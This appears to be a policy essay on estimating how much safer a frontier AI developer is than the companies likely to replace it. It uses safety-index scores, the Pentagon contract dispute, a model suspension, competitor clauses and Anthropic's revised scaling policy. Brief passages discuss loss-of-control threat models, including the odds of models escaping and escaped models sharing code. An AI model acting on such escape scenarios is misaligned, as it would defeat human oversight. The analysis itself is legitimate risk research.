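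The Pentagon's choices show that the reason a developer exits affects who replaces it. Anthropic lost its place because it insisted on certain limits, so the Pentagon picked companies that would sign without them. This pushes the selection toward more permissive companies than choosing by model quality or market share would. If Anthropic had gone bankrupt instead, the Pentagon would still have wanted the same terms, but Anthropic's ordinary business customers would not have chosen replacements on that basis.

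The Pentagon also chose several successors. Cameron Stanley, who leads its AI work, said it wanted to avoid relying on any one supplier. The eight companies it chose vary widely in safety practice. OpenAI and Google DeepMind came second and third in the latest AI Safety Index, while xAI came seventh. Some of the others, such as Oracle, mainly supply computing power. WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026) reports that officials did not disclose contract values, timing or which models would run first. Without knowing how much work each company does, nobody can say whether the group's overall safety practice is closer to OpenAI's or xAI's.

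OpenAI needed a day to sign, but replacing a working system takes longer. Axios' *Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment* (2026) quotes an administration official saying before the split that rival models "are just behind" for specialized government uses, which would complicate a sudden switch. The six-month phase-out also suggests that switching takes time.

This was a small loss for Anthropic as a whole, since the contract was worth up to $200 million and the company's annual revenue was $14 billion. Amodei (2026) writes in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the supply chain designation covers only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts, so most customers could carry on as before. The Decoder reports that after OpenAI announced its deal, users pushed the Claude app past ChatGPT to the top of Apple's App Store. Anthropic kept its researchers and chips,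 so the episode is evidence of little beyond who takes over government work.

OpenAI wrote its contract terms while journalists and its own users were comparing them with Anthropic's. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would have faced less pressure to publish the contract's wording or tighten it. A company's behavior while it has a careful competitor may therefore make it look like a better replacement than it would prove to be once that competitor was gone.

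### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The other withdrawal of 2026 involved Anthropic's best model. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and the related Claude Mythos 5. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic had no quick way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

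Fable 5 was suspended about three days after its launch. It had entered the Intelligence Index in first place, nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model. Four days into the suspension, Artificial Analysis (2026) published results from a test in which AI judges compare models' work, on a scale that sets human performance at 1,000. Fable 5 led with 1,818 but was unavailable. Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.8 came next with 1,638, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 1,531.

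These numbers are ratings of the kind used in chess. If the scale follows the usual convention, one model beats another with probability 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the difference between their ratings, and Fable 5 would beat Opus 4.8 about 74% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 84% of the time. Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout, so the best substitute for Fable 5 on this test was Opus 4.8, from the same company, which rated 180 points lower. If all of Anthropic's models had gone offline, the best substitute would have been GPT-5.5, which rated 287 points lower.

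It is unclear exactly when access returned. Remote OpenClaw's *Claude Fable 5 News* (2026) was still explaining the suspension in late June, and Raschka's figures imply that Claude Fable 5.1 was publicly available by 1 September. So users were without a public Fable model for at least four days and less than twelve weeks, and probably for more than two weeks.

No good public figures show where Fable 5's users went. Many may have gone back to Opus 4.8, which they had been able to use a week earlier, but that is a guess. There is also no solid evidence that rivals changed their prices, release dates or safeguards in response. Daily usage figures from a service that sells access to many companies' models would help show where users went. Rivals' responses would be harder to establish, because a company that brings forward a release seldom admits that a competitor's trouble was the reason.

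Even with such data, a short gap would be weak evidence about the effects of a permanent exit. Customers who expect a model to come back may wait, or use something worse, instead of rebuilding their software around a competitor. Rivals can offer only the models they already have, since they can't train a new one in a few weeks. Anthropic's researchers stayed at Anthropic, and its chips were still running its other models. A short gap therefore understates how much of a developer's place rivals would fill a year after a real closure.

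Who replaces a developer also depends on why its models became unavailable, and an export control order could lead foreign and American users to different replacements. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide, describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls, with broad implications for other developers. If the government applied the same rule to every leading American model, foreign users could not switch from Anthropic's leading models to those of OpenAI or Google. They would have to use weaker American models or turn to developers elsewhere, such as the makers of Kimi. American users could still use the leading American models, provided that companies could check their nationality.

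### Would the place go to OpenAI or stay empty?

A plausible first guess is that OpenAI would take Anthropic's place, since it has the second-ranked model and took on classified military work almost at once. If so, the change would make little difference to safety practice, because Anthropic has at most a small lead in the parts of the AI Safety Index most relevant to catastrophic risk.

The opposing view is that few companies could match Anthropic, so its place might stay empty for a time. The world would then have less frontier work, which may matter more than a modest difference in safety practices. The best evidence for this view comes from June, when Anthropic had a large lead and the closest model to Fable 5 was another Anthropic model.

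The main disagreement is over how large Anthropic's lead would be when it left, and that lead keeps changing. Its advantage over its nearest rival on the Intelligence Index was nearly five points in June, one point on 27 October and about three points in late November, although the June figure comes from an older version of the index. Three points is less than OpenAI gained between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and much less than the 11 points by which Google's best score rose between 27 October and 18 November. At that pace, rivals would probably fill the gap at the top within a few months, though they might take longer without Anthropic to compete with.

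Even during those months, only work that needs the very best model would lack a substitute. Most customers could switch to another developer on the first day. The claim that no one would fill Anthropic's place is therefore strongest for its most difficult research and weakest for ordinary coding, where Google's model already scores as well.

OpenAI is unlikely to take all of Anthropic's business. Google's coding results would attract many of Anthropic's business customers, cheaper open models would take some of the routine work, and the Pentagon deliberately spread its contracts across companies. A reasonable replacement mix for Anthropic would give OpenAI and Google DeepMind the largest shares, with a smaller share for xAI and open-weight developers. For government work that Anthropic refuses on principle, the mix should give more permissive companies a larger share.

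The same dispute barely arises for other developers, because the top place can be empty only if the leading company leaves. If OpenAI or Google DeepMind left, a stronger model would already be on the market, and Anthropic would probably take over much of the work. If xAI left, the three leaders could serve its customers, and all have much better safety grades.

A permanent closure, unlike a suspension, would also free up Anthropic's researchers and chips. A company that hired those people and bought or rented those chips could use them to close the remaining gap, so the closure would tend to help produce a replacement for Anthropic. That company need not be the one that got the customers. If most of the chips went to xAI, for example, the replacement mix for future frontier models would look much worse than the mix for today's customers.

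## How is a replacement-level baseline calculated?

A replacement-level baseline is the weighted average of the scores of the companies in the replacement mix, and the practice gap is the difference between the developer's score and that baseline. Once an analyst has the mix and the scores, the arithmetic takes a minute or two. Choosing which companies and practices to include is harder, and depending on that choice, the same scores can make a developer look slightly better or far better than its replacements.

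### The procedure

1. Pick the place. Anthropic's business customers, its role as maker of the top-ranked model and its former Pentagon work would go to different successors, so each needs its own calculation.
2. Estimate the replacement mix, giving each likely successor a share. If part of the place would stay empty, leave that part out, so that the shares of the rest add up to 100%.
3. Score the developer and each successor on the practices that matter for that place. Safeguards against misuse matter most where a model has millions of users. Security matters most for whoever holds the most capable model, since its weights are the ones most worth stealing.
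4. Multiply each successor's score by its share and add the results to get the baseline. Subtract the baseline from the developer's own score to get the practice gap.
5. Repeat with other plausible shares and scores, and report the range.

The replacement-level baseline is B = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where wᵢ is successor i's share and sᵢ is its score. The practice gap is the developer's score minus B.

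A weighted mix is the only baseline that uses all five steps. People also use simpler ones, which suit different questions:

| Baseline | Question |
|---|---|
| Nearest rival | What if the closest competitor took over everything? |
| Weighted mix | What practice should we expect from the companies likely to take over? |
| Plain mean | What if every rated rival took an equal share? |
| Median | Is this developer more careful than a typical company? |
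| Weakest capable rival | How careless could the replacement be? |
| Peer ceiling | How much better could a developer do by copying its rivals? |
| Legal minimum | What would any successor have to do, however little it cared? |

The nearest rival is the one closest in capability to the developer being assessed, regardless of its safety score. Which developer counts as the weakest capable rival depends on the capability threshold the analyst sets.

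### Anthropic's gap, from 0.38 to 2.01

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 scores are enough to calculate most of these. Suppose OpenAI would take over 60% of Anthropic's work, Google DeepMind 30% and Meta 10%. These shares are assumptions, but they fit the evidence that Anthropic's two closest rivals would take most of its work. The baseline is then (0.6 × 2.28) + (0.3 × 2.01) + (0.1 × 1.32), or 2.10.

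| Baseline for Anthropic (2.66) | Score | Practice gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest rival (OpenAI) | 2.28 | 0.38 |
| Assumed 60/30/10 mix | 2.10 | 0.56 |
| Mean of the other eight companies | 1.10 | 1.56 |
| Median of the other eight | 0.875 | 1.79 |
| Weakest capable rival (xAI) | 0.65 | 2.01 |

Anthropic's gap is almost five times larger when measured against the median than against the nearest rival, even though the grades are the same. The mean and median are low because four of the other eight companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, have low grades. The unweighted mean gives Mistral's 0.33 the same weight as OpenAI's 2.28, as if Anthropic's customers were equally likely to move to either.

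A gap of 1.79 is a fair comparison of Anthropic's caution with that of the typical company in the index, but it is a poor estimate of what would change if Anthropic closed. A gap of 0.38 to 0.56 is a much better estimate of that change.

The mean and median also have to exclude the developer being assessed. If the mean included Anthropic's score, the baseline would rise to 1.27 and the gap would shrink to 1.39, because Anthropic would be compared partly with itself.

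The table lists xAI as the weakest capable rival because SaferAI counts it among the five leaders in model capabilities. If DeepSeek also counted as capable, the baseline would fall to 0.47. The makers of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, have no grade.

The index is too coarse for a useful peer ceiling. In every domain, OpenAI has the best letter grade among Anthropic's rivals, sometimes tied with Google DeepMind. A company that combined the rivals' best domain scores would therefore get only 2.28 to 2.38, which is below Anthropic's own score. Anthropic could still learn from its rivals, but one grade for a whole domain doesn't show which individual practices are worth copying.

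The legal minimum has no score either. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of relevant laws in California, New York and Illinois, but only as a reference point for their own judgment. The institute writes that the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than the companies' own leadership on safety. Those three scored between 0.47 and 0.88, so a successor that did little beyond obeying similar rules might score roughly in that range. The range could be different under American law.

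### OpenAI and xAI

The choice of baseline affects both the size of OpenAI's gap and whether it is positive or negative. The baseline below for OpenAI weights Anthropic at 60%, Google DeepMind at 30% and Meta at 10%. For xAI, the baseline weights the three leaders equally, since any of them could serve its customers.

| Baseline | OpenAI's gap (score 2.28) | xAI's gap (score 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
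| Nearest rival | −0.38 (Anthropic) | −1.63 (if OpenAI) |
| Assumed mix | −0.05 | −1.67 |
| Mean of the other eight | +1.13 | −0.70 |
| Median of the other eight | +1.41 | −0.45 |
| Weakest capable rival | +1.63 (xAI) | −0.67 (Meta) |

OpenAI is much more careful than the typical company in the index, but about as careful as its likely successors, or slightly less. If Anthropic and Google DeepMind were the only successors, OpenAI would score below its replacement baseline whenever Anthropic took more than about 42% of its place. Whether OpenAI is better than its replacement therefore depends largely on where its customers and staff would go.

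xAI is below all five baselines, so the analyst doesn't need to know the replacement mix precisely to conclude that its likely successors have better practices. The gap would turn positive only if nearly all of its place went to companies like DeepSeek and Mistral.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Moving a tenth of Anthropic's place from OpenAI to Google DeepMind lowers the baseline by 0.03, but moving that tenth to xAI instead lowers it by 0.16. Finding out how much work would go to low-scoring companies is therefore more useful than predicting exactly how the two leaders would split the rest.

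A wider mix of replacements lowers the baseline. If OpenAI took 45%, Google DeepMind 35%, xAI 10% and open-weight developers 10%, the baseline would be 1.84 and the gap 0.82, using DeepSeek's score for the open-weight group. For classified military work, an illustrative split of 40% to OpenAI, 30% to Google DeepMind and 30% to xAI gives a baseline of 1.71 and a gap of 0.95.

If nobody would take over part of a developer's work, that share should be left out of the average, because work that nobody does has no safety practices to score. Suppose that nobody took over a fifth of Anthropic's work and the rest went to the 60/30/10 mix. The practice baseline should stay at 2.10. Scoring the missing fifth as zero would cut it to 1.68 and raise Anthropic's gap to 0.98. The missing share belongs in the estimate of the risk gap, since less frontier work may mean less risk.

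The scores are uncertain too. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how far its reviewers disagreed. A partial substitute is to repeat the calculation for earlier editions of the index, keeping the 60/30/10 mix fixed:

| Anthropic's gap over | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| 60/30/10 mix | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
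| Mean of the other companies | 1.45 | 1.27 | 1.56 |
| Median of the other companies | 1.50 | 1.55 | 1.79 |

Between the last two editions, Anthropic's lead over the mean rose by 0.29, although its own score fell by 0.01. Adding Mistral accounts for 0.11 of the rise, and most of the remainder comes from lower scores for xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Anthropic's leads over OpenAI and the mix hardly changed. A baseline built from likely successors is less sensitive to which companies the rater includes.

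Random error in the scores also affects the gap. If each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of σ, the gap has a standard deviation of σ × √(1 + w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²). A σ of 0.2 points is a guess, but not an extreme one, since Google DeepMind's score moved by 0.32 within half a year. The gap would then have a standard deviation of about 0.24 when the baseline is the 60/30/10 mix and about 0.28 when it is OpenAI alone.

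If the errors follow a normal distribution, Anthropic's true gap, estimated at 0.56, is very likely above zero, and its estimated lead of 0.38 over OpenAI has about a 90% chance of being above zero. OpenAI's true gap, estimated at −0.05, could easily be positive. These odds account only for noise in the grading, not for the possibility that the grades measure the wrong things.

### Better than typical, well short of the best

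SaferAI's scores for safety frameworks are fine-grained enough to give a peer ceiling. The table compares four developers' scores with the 18% median and 51% ceiling that Stelling and colleagues calculated.

| Company | Score | Compared with the median | Compared with the peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | +16 | −17 |
| OpenAI | 33% | +15 | −18 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | +2 | −31 |
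| xAI | 16% | −2 | −35 |

The 51% includes practices at which Anthropic is best, such as its trust outside the board. Under the weights in the paper's appendix, removing them would lower the ceiling to about 48%, still about 14 points above Anthropic's score.

On this scale the 60/30/10 mix of likely successors scores 28%, 6 points below Anthropic. Anthropic can be somewhat better than its likely successors and much better than a typical company, and still have plenty of room to improve. The ceiling is the most useful of these numbers to a company deciding what to do next, because having careless rivals doesn't make a company look better against it.

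### Why one total isn't enough

A developer can have a higher total score than its replacements and still be worse on a particular practice. The appendix by Stelling and colleagues gives separate scores for four practices that bear directly on catastrophic risk. The table compares Anthropic and OpenAI with their replacement mixes. Each company's mix is 60% the other company, 30% Google DeepMind and 10% Meta. The gaps are in percentage points, rounded.

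| Practice, as promised in the framework | Anthropic's score | Anthropic's gap | OpenAI's score | OpenAI's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluating dangerous capabilities | 64% | +33 | 36% | −12 |
| Security measures | 40% | +8 | 40% | +8 |
| Safeguards against misuse | 40% | +2 | 40% | +2 |
| Measures against loss of control | 14% | −11 | 30% | +14 |
| Overall score | 34% | +6 | 33% | +5 |

Anthropic and OpenAI have nearly the same overall gap, but Anthropic is far ahead of its likely successors on evaluations and behind them on measures against loss of control, while OpenAI is behind on evaluations and ahead on loss of control. Someone mainly worried about bioweapons could therefore draw different conclusions about each company from these rows than someone mainly worried about a model escaping control.

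OpenAI's lead on loss of control deserves caution because most of its 30% score comes from half marks for describing what its safety measures should achieve. The researchers say these descriptions are closer to goals than to measurable thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's panel gave both companies a D+ for Existential Safety.

xAI's framework is below its baseline on all four practices. Compared with an equal split among the three leaders, it is 39 points behind on evaluations and 35 behind on security.

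Choosing a different replacement can reverse the result for a single practice. Suppose Microsoft, which scores 18% overall, took over Anthropic's business customers. Anthropic would be 16 points ahead overall and 14 ahead on evaluations, but 9 behind on security. Compared with Amazon, which has the best security score of the twelve, Anthropic would be 51 points ahead on evaluations and 34 behind on security. The comparison should also take the specific product into account. Amazon has published the weights of its Ergo model, so a plan for keeping weights secret does not protect that model.

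AI Lab Watch's scores, which cover more than written promises, show a similar pattern. In July 2025 Anthropic scored 6 points higher than Google DeepMind overall, but Google DeepMind scored higher on planning and, by small margins, on extreme security and preventing scheming.

Averaging practices into one score assumes that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. This isn't always true, since careful testing provides little protection once a model's weights have been stolen. The Future of Life Institute's index leaves out weight security, so Anthropic's gap of 0.56 contains almost no information about it.

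Raters can also disagree about a single practice. SaferAI puts Anthropic 28 points ahead of OpenAI on evaluations, but the Future of Life Institute's panel gave OpenAI the best Risk Assessment score. SaferAI gave Anthropic full marks, and OpenAI none, for committing to repeat its tests on a schedule. The panel looked at the tests companies had run on their latest models. Two reviewers thought OpenAI's tests covered the widest range of risks, while another praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and for the ability to do AI research autonomously. On this evidence, Anthropic promises more testing than OpenAI, but it is unclear which company does more.

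## What raises or lowers the baseline over time?

A replacement-level baseline describes rivals' safety practices at one point in time, and those practices keep changing. Developers copy one another's safety measures, cite one another's weak measures as a reason to relax their own, and obey some of the same laws. A developer may therefore have helped set the baseline that analysts compare it with.

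Suppose a careful developer scores 3 out of 4. Its rivals would have scored 1 on their own, but they copied some of its practices and now score 2. The practice gap is one point, which leaves out the point by which the developer improved its rivals. A developer that influences its competitors will therefore look less special than an equally careful one that doesn't. If the rivals slipped back to 1, the gap would double even though the developer had not improved and the world had become more dangerous.

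If the developer then closed, the effect would depend on whether its rivals kept the practices they had copied. That depends partly on why they adopted them.

### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, but the idea came from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, helped METR develop the idea and pitch it to companies. OpenAI published a test version of its framework later that year, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

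A few days after that, the governments of South Korea and the UK held an AI summit in Seoul. METR reports that sixteen companies agreed there to publish frameworks, and four more have joined since. Nine of the twelve frameworks METR had counted by December 2025 appeared after the summit.

The first three frameworks are hard to explain as legal compliance, since no law required them. But in late 2023 the UK held the first AI safety summit and the White House issued an executive order on AI, so a company that published a framework had something to show politicians.

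Government pressure explains the later frameworks better than imitation of Anthropic does. The Seoul signatories had promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first ones that month. They could have copied Anthropic at any time in the previous sixteen months.

Imitation still explains a lot about what companies wrote. A nonprofit supplied the idea, three developers showed it was practical by producing such documents, and governments made it normal by asking for the same kind of document. Most of the later frameworks have the same structure. Nine of the twelve set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The most common concerns are also the same: biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

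Anthropic's chief executive gives his company more of the credit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes a "Race to the Top" in which rivals can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes and have to match its practices to compete for staff. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Once a few candidates have done this, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

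Amodei's claim is plausible, because a few thousand researchers have a lot of bargaining power in this industry. But he has an obvious interest in it, and he doesn't name the companies or practices involved. A good test would be to list the practices that rivals adopted after Anthropic did and before any government asked for them. OpenAI's first framework would be on that list, but those of Meta, Microsoft and Amazon would not.

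The spread of frameworks to twelve companies also raised the baseline by less than it might seem, because companies can copy a framework's format without copying its strictness. SaferAI's scores for the twelve range from 8% to 35%. METR notes that NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks do not focus solely on catastrophic risk. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs, which are serious problems but different from catastrophic risk.

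### Competitor clauses

The same companies have also copied a way of relaxing their standards, the competitor clause, which lets a developer lower its safeguards or drop a pause because of what its rivals do. Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a narrow one. Williams and colleagues explain that it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor heading for an imminent global catastrophe, and only after Anthropic had consulted government authorities.

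Anthropic broadened the clause in October 2024. By April 2025, five other companies had frameworks that Williams and colleagues read as allowing something similar. The table describes the wording as of October 2025.

| Company | How rivals' models could affect its safeguards |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It might lower them if a rival passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then admit the overall level of risk and press the US government to act. |
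| OpenAI | It could adjust them if a rival released a highly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, subject to several conditions. |
| Google DeepMind | It might reduce security for a model no more capable than public models with weaker security. |
| Meta | It treated a risk as critical only if the harm would not happen without its own model. |
| Microsoft | It considered how much a model helped beyond existing tools, including open-weight models. |
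| Amazon | It considered how much a model helped beyond public research and existing tools, which might include rivals' models. |

The clauses differ in strength. Anthropic and OpenAI would have to decide openly to lower their safeguards. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison part of how they measure risk, so if a rival released a dangerous model, their own next model could count as less dangerous without anyone invoking a clause. Amazon is the weakest example, since the kind of tool its framework mentions is internet search.

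OpenAI attached the most conditions to relaxing its safeguards. It must rigorously confirm that the rival's model is dangerous and poorly protected, and judge that relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

The rationale for these clauses is that if a terrorist can already get help from one company's model, a second company that blocks the same request may protect nobody. Safeguards also cost money and slow releases, although no company gave this as a reason in its framework.

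To use a clause responsibly, a company has to establish three things:

- The rival's model really is that capable. This is difficult even for a company's own models. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it couldn't tell whether the model had crossed the threshold that required them. For a rival's model it would have to rely mostly on public documents, which can be incomplete or exaggerated.
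- The rival's safeguards really are weaker. Companies keep some of their safeguards secret, and two different techniques can work equally well. Companies also seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work.
- Relaxing its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. The company first has to decide how much of an increase is "meaningful", and then work out which safeguards it can relax without exceeding that.

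Williams and colleagues point out that no framework explained how the company would do any of this. If a company got each of the three judgments right 80% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all three right only 51% of the time. Real errors would probably also be biased, because a company under commercial pressure has a reason to think its rivals are careless.

Even a company that judged its rivals correctly could increase the total risk by relaxing its own rules. For misuse, the clause assumes that criminals know about the rival's less restricted model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. But a criminal may know only the most famous chatbot, and would benefit if that one relaxed its rules. A criminal might also get further by using two models together, if one is better at chemistry and the other at planning.

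The number of accidents depends on how many people use a model. If a model sometimes encourages suicidal people to harm themselves, relaxing the safeguards on a second popular model exposes more people to that danger, however bad the first one is.

The argument for a competitor clause is weakest for loss of control, because each poorly controlled model adds a separate chance of disaster. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1% chance of escaping. If the chances are independent, the risk that at least one model escapes is 1.99% with two such models and about 6.8% with seven. Escaped models might also exchange code or make one another's behavior worse.

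Standards can also erode. One careless company could cause several others to relax at once, or each could make small changes that add up unnoticed. OpenAI's promise to keep its standards above those of the rival it is reacting to only slightly limits how far they can fall. If every leading developer followed the same rule, they could all keep their promises and still end up just above the least careful company.

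Lawsuits might discourage companies from using these clauses. A company that identified a danger, protected against it and then removed the protection would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare such companies to five asbestos mines that employed the same miner, where exposure at any two was enough to cause his cancer. Each mine could argue that he would have become ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

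### A transport rule that works the other way

Other industries also compare new products with existing ones, but usually to keep standards up. European transport regulation uses the principle *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("globally at least as good"), which requires that a new system be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

Suppose the best metro lines have one serious accident per billion kilometers. A new line has to do at least as well, and if it does better, it can become the standard for the next one. Under a rule like OpenAI's, the operator could point to a rival with four accidents per billion kilometers and relax its own standard to anything below four. Both rules set the standard by comparison, but the first compares the operator with the best lines and the second lets it use a less safe rival.

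Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers. They do find similar reasoning in virus research, where one more laboratory studying a virus that others already study may add little risk. But those laboratories work under strict government supervision, while AI developers mostly apply competitor clauses to themselves.

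The clauses do respond to a real problem, however. The Frontier Model Forum, whose six members are the same six companies, explains that a fixed standard could hold back a careful developer while others carry on with weaker protections. A standard that moves with the industry avoids this but allows "risk creep". A regulator can avoid both problems by imposing a fixed standard on every developer, which a single company cannot do.

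### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy around this problem. It had described the previous version, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which Anthropic would "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind.

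The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, still promises delays in some circumstances:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a significant lead | To delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead |
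| All relevant competitors have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

The first two promises apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or that seem to have doubled the pace of AI progress. The third works in the opposite direction from a competitor clause, because it obliges Anthropic to try to improve when a rival does.

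The table has no row for a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, which is roughly the situation today. Three developers are near the top, and others with much worse safety grades are not far behind. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the table doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to.

In exchange, the policy requires Anthropic to publish a report every three to six months on the risks of its models and whether it thinks the benefits justify them. If Anthropic decides to go ahead partly because competitors are just as dangerous, it must describe what it knows about them and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, the board and Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust both have to approve the report. Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or invoke an exception.

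Karnofsky led the rewrite. He argues that promising to pause unilaterally was never a good idea, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity. He also thinks the promise distorted Anthropic's judgment. Declaring that a model had crossed a dangerous threshold might have forced the company to stop work at enormous cost, so its staff felt pressure to conclude that the model hadn't crossed it. He doesn't believe they made unreasonable decisions, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

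He also expects evidence about future risks to stay inconclusive for a long time, and a company that paused on such evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm and might benefit its rivals. Anthropic, for example, adopted stronger protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomized trial, it still had no convincing evidence that the risk was high.

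He also considers some of the old goals impossible. Anthropic would have needed to protect its models from the hackers of powerful states, perhaps within two years, and he saw no realistic way to do so without a pause that could last years. He prefers goals that are ambitious but achievable, and there is some evidence for this approach. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company finished building an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards in October, almost three months early. The goal was for the system to match or exceed everything that outside participants in the company's bug bounty program could find.

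Critics answer that the whole purpose of the old policy was to constrain Anthropic. They say a promise to pause should apply when a company can't secure a dangerous model in time. They also object that the new policy mostly asks for a "strong argument" that risks are contained and leaves Anthropic's leaders to judge whether their own argument is strong. Other critics doubt that outside reviewers would change this, since Anthropic could release a model despite a negative review.

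People also disagree about how much changed. Karnofsky says the policy always allowed revision if other developers didn't adopt similar commitments. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replies that the old policy was clearly presented as unconditional, so making it conditional on competitors is a massive change. The 2024 competitor clause partly supports Karnofsky, because anyone who read that far would have known that Anthropic might relax its safeguards. But the policy's opening pages gave a much firmer impression, and Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.

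The argument about distorted judgment seems the strongest one for the change, because a company that has to punish itself for finding a danger has a reason not to find it. The same reasoning suggests that the company shouldn't make the decision itself, and Karnofsky agrees that companies can't be left to handle these risks alone. His weakest claim is that a firm promise would do little good because no frontier company would keep it, since a company can make that prediction come true by withdrawing its promise.

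### Four companies weaken their promises

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a dangerous threshold. Some cited their competitors' actions. Axios sees this as a sign that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have established a durable replacement.

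Anthropic's rewrite can't have caused all of this, because Google DeepMind's competitor clause dates from February 2025 and OpenAI's from April 2025. GovAI welcomes the honesty of Anthropic's change but worries that other companies will use it as an excuse. That could still happen. The institute stopped collecting evidence just over three months after Anthropic's announcement, which was too early to see much of a reaction.

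The baseline depends heavily on these four companies. In December 2025, METR counted nine frameworks with conditions for halting a release and eight with conditions for halting development, and all four companies were in both counts. SaferAI considers five companies leaders in capability: these four and xAI, which had conditions for halting a release but none for halting development. A weakened promise still has some value, since Anthropic would have to pause in some circumstances. But predictions of a replacement's behavior based on the 2025 frameworks would now be too optimistic.

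Comparing a developer's practices with those of its likely replacements would miss a decline they all share. The most likely replacements for each of the top three developers are the other two, followed by Meta. When all four relax their practices together, the gaps between them hardly change, even though each is less strongly committed to stopping.

The companies' actions since then have been somewhat more encouraging. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by six weeks to develop better protections, including against unauthorized hacking. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. OpenAI had already shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September. Both companies had weakened their promises to pause, but they still held back models within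 about two months of each other.

Neither case is a strong test of Karnofsky's prediction that no company would pause or slow development by a significant amount, and these delays don't disprove it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in general release, and a company can keep training and using a model that it hasn't released. Six weeks is also short.

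*Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause. One day's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't fit the idea that caution always hurts a company. Nolan also notes that Anthropic was facing growing criticism from the AI safety community, so it may have been responding to its critics as well as to the risks.

OpenAI may be moving in the same direction. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI also wants to pace the frontier. This could be the Race to the Top that Amodei describes, or a shared response to the break-in at Hugging Face and the political pressure that followed.

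### Laws as a floor

Laws can stop the baseline from falling below a certain level. Four sets of rules apply to some or all of the leading developers:

| Rules | Main requirement | Who has to follow them |
|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Define measurable tiers of risk for each danger, including at least one that the model has not reached | Companies that sign it |
| California's Senate Bill 53 | Write, publish and comply with a framework for catastrophic risk | Large frontier developers |
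| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a framework for catastrophic risk | Frontier developers |
| White House accord | Internal controls, independent audits and board oversight | Six companies that agreed to it |

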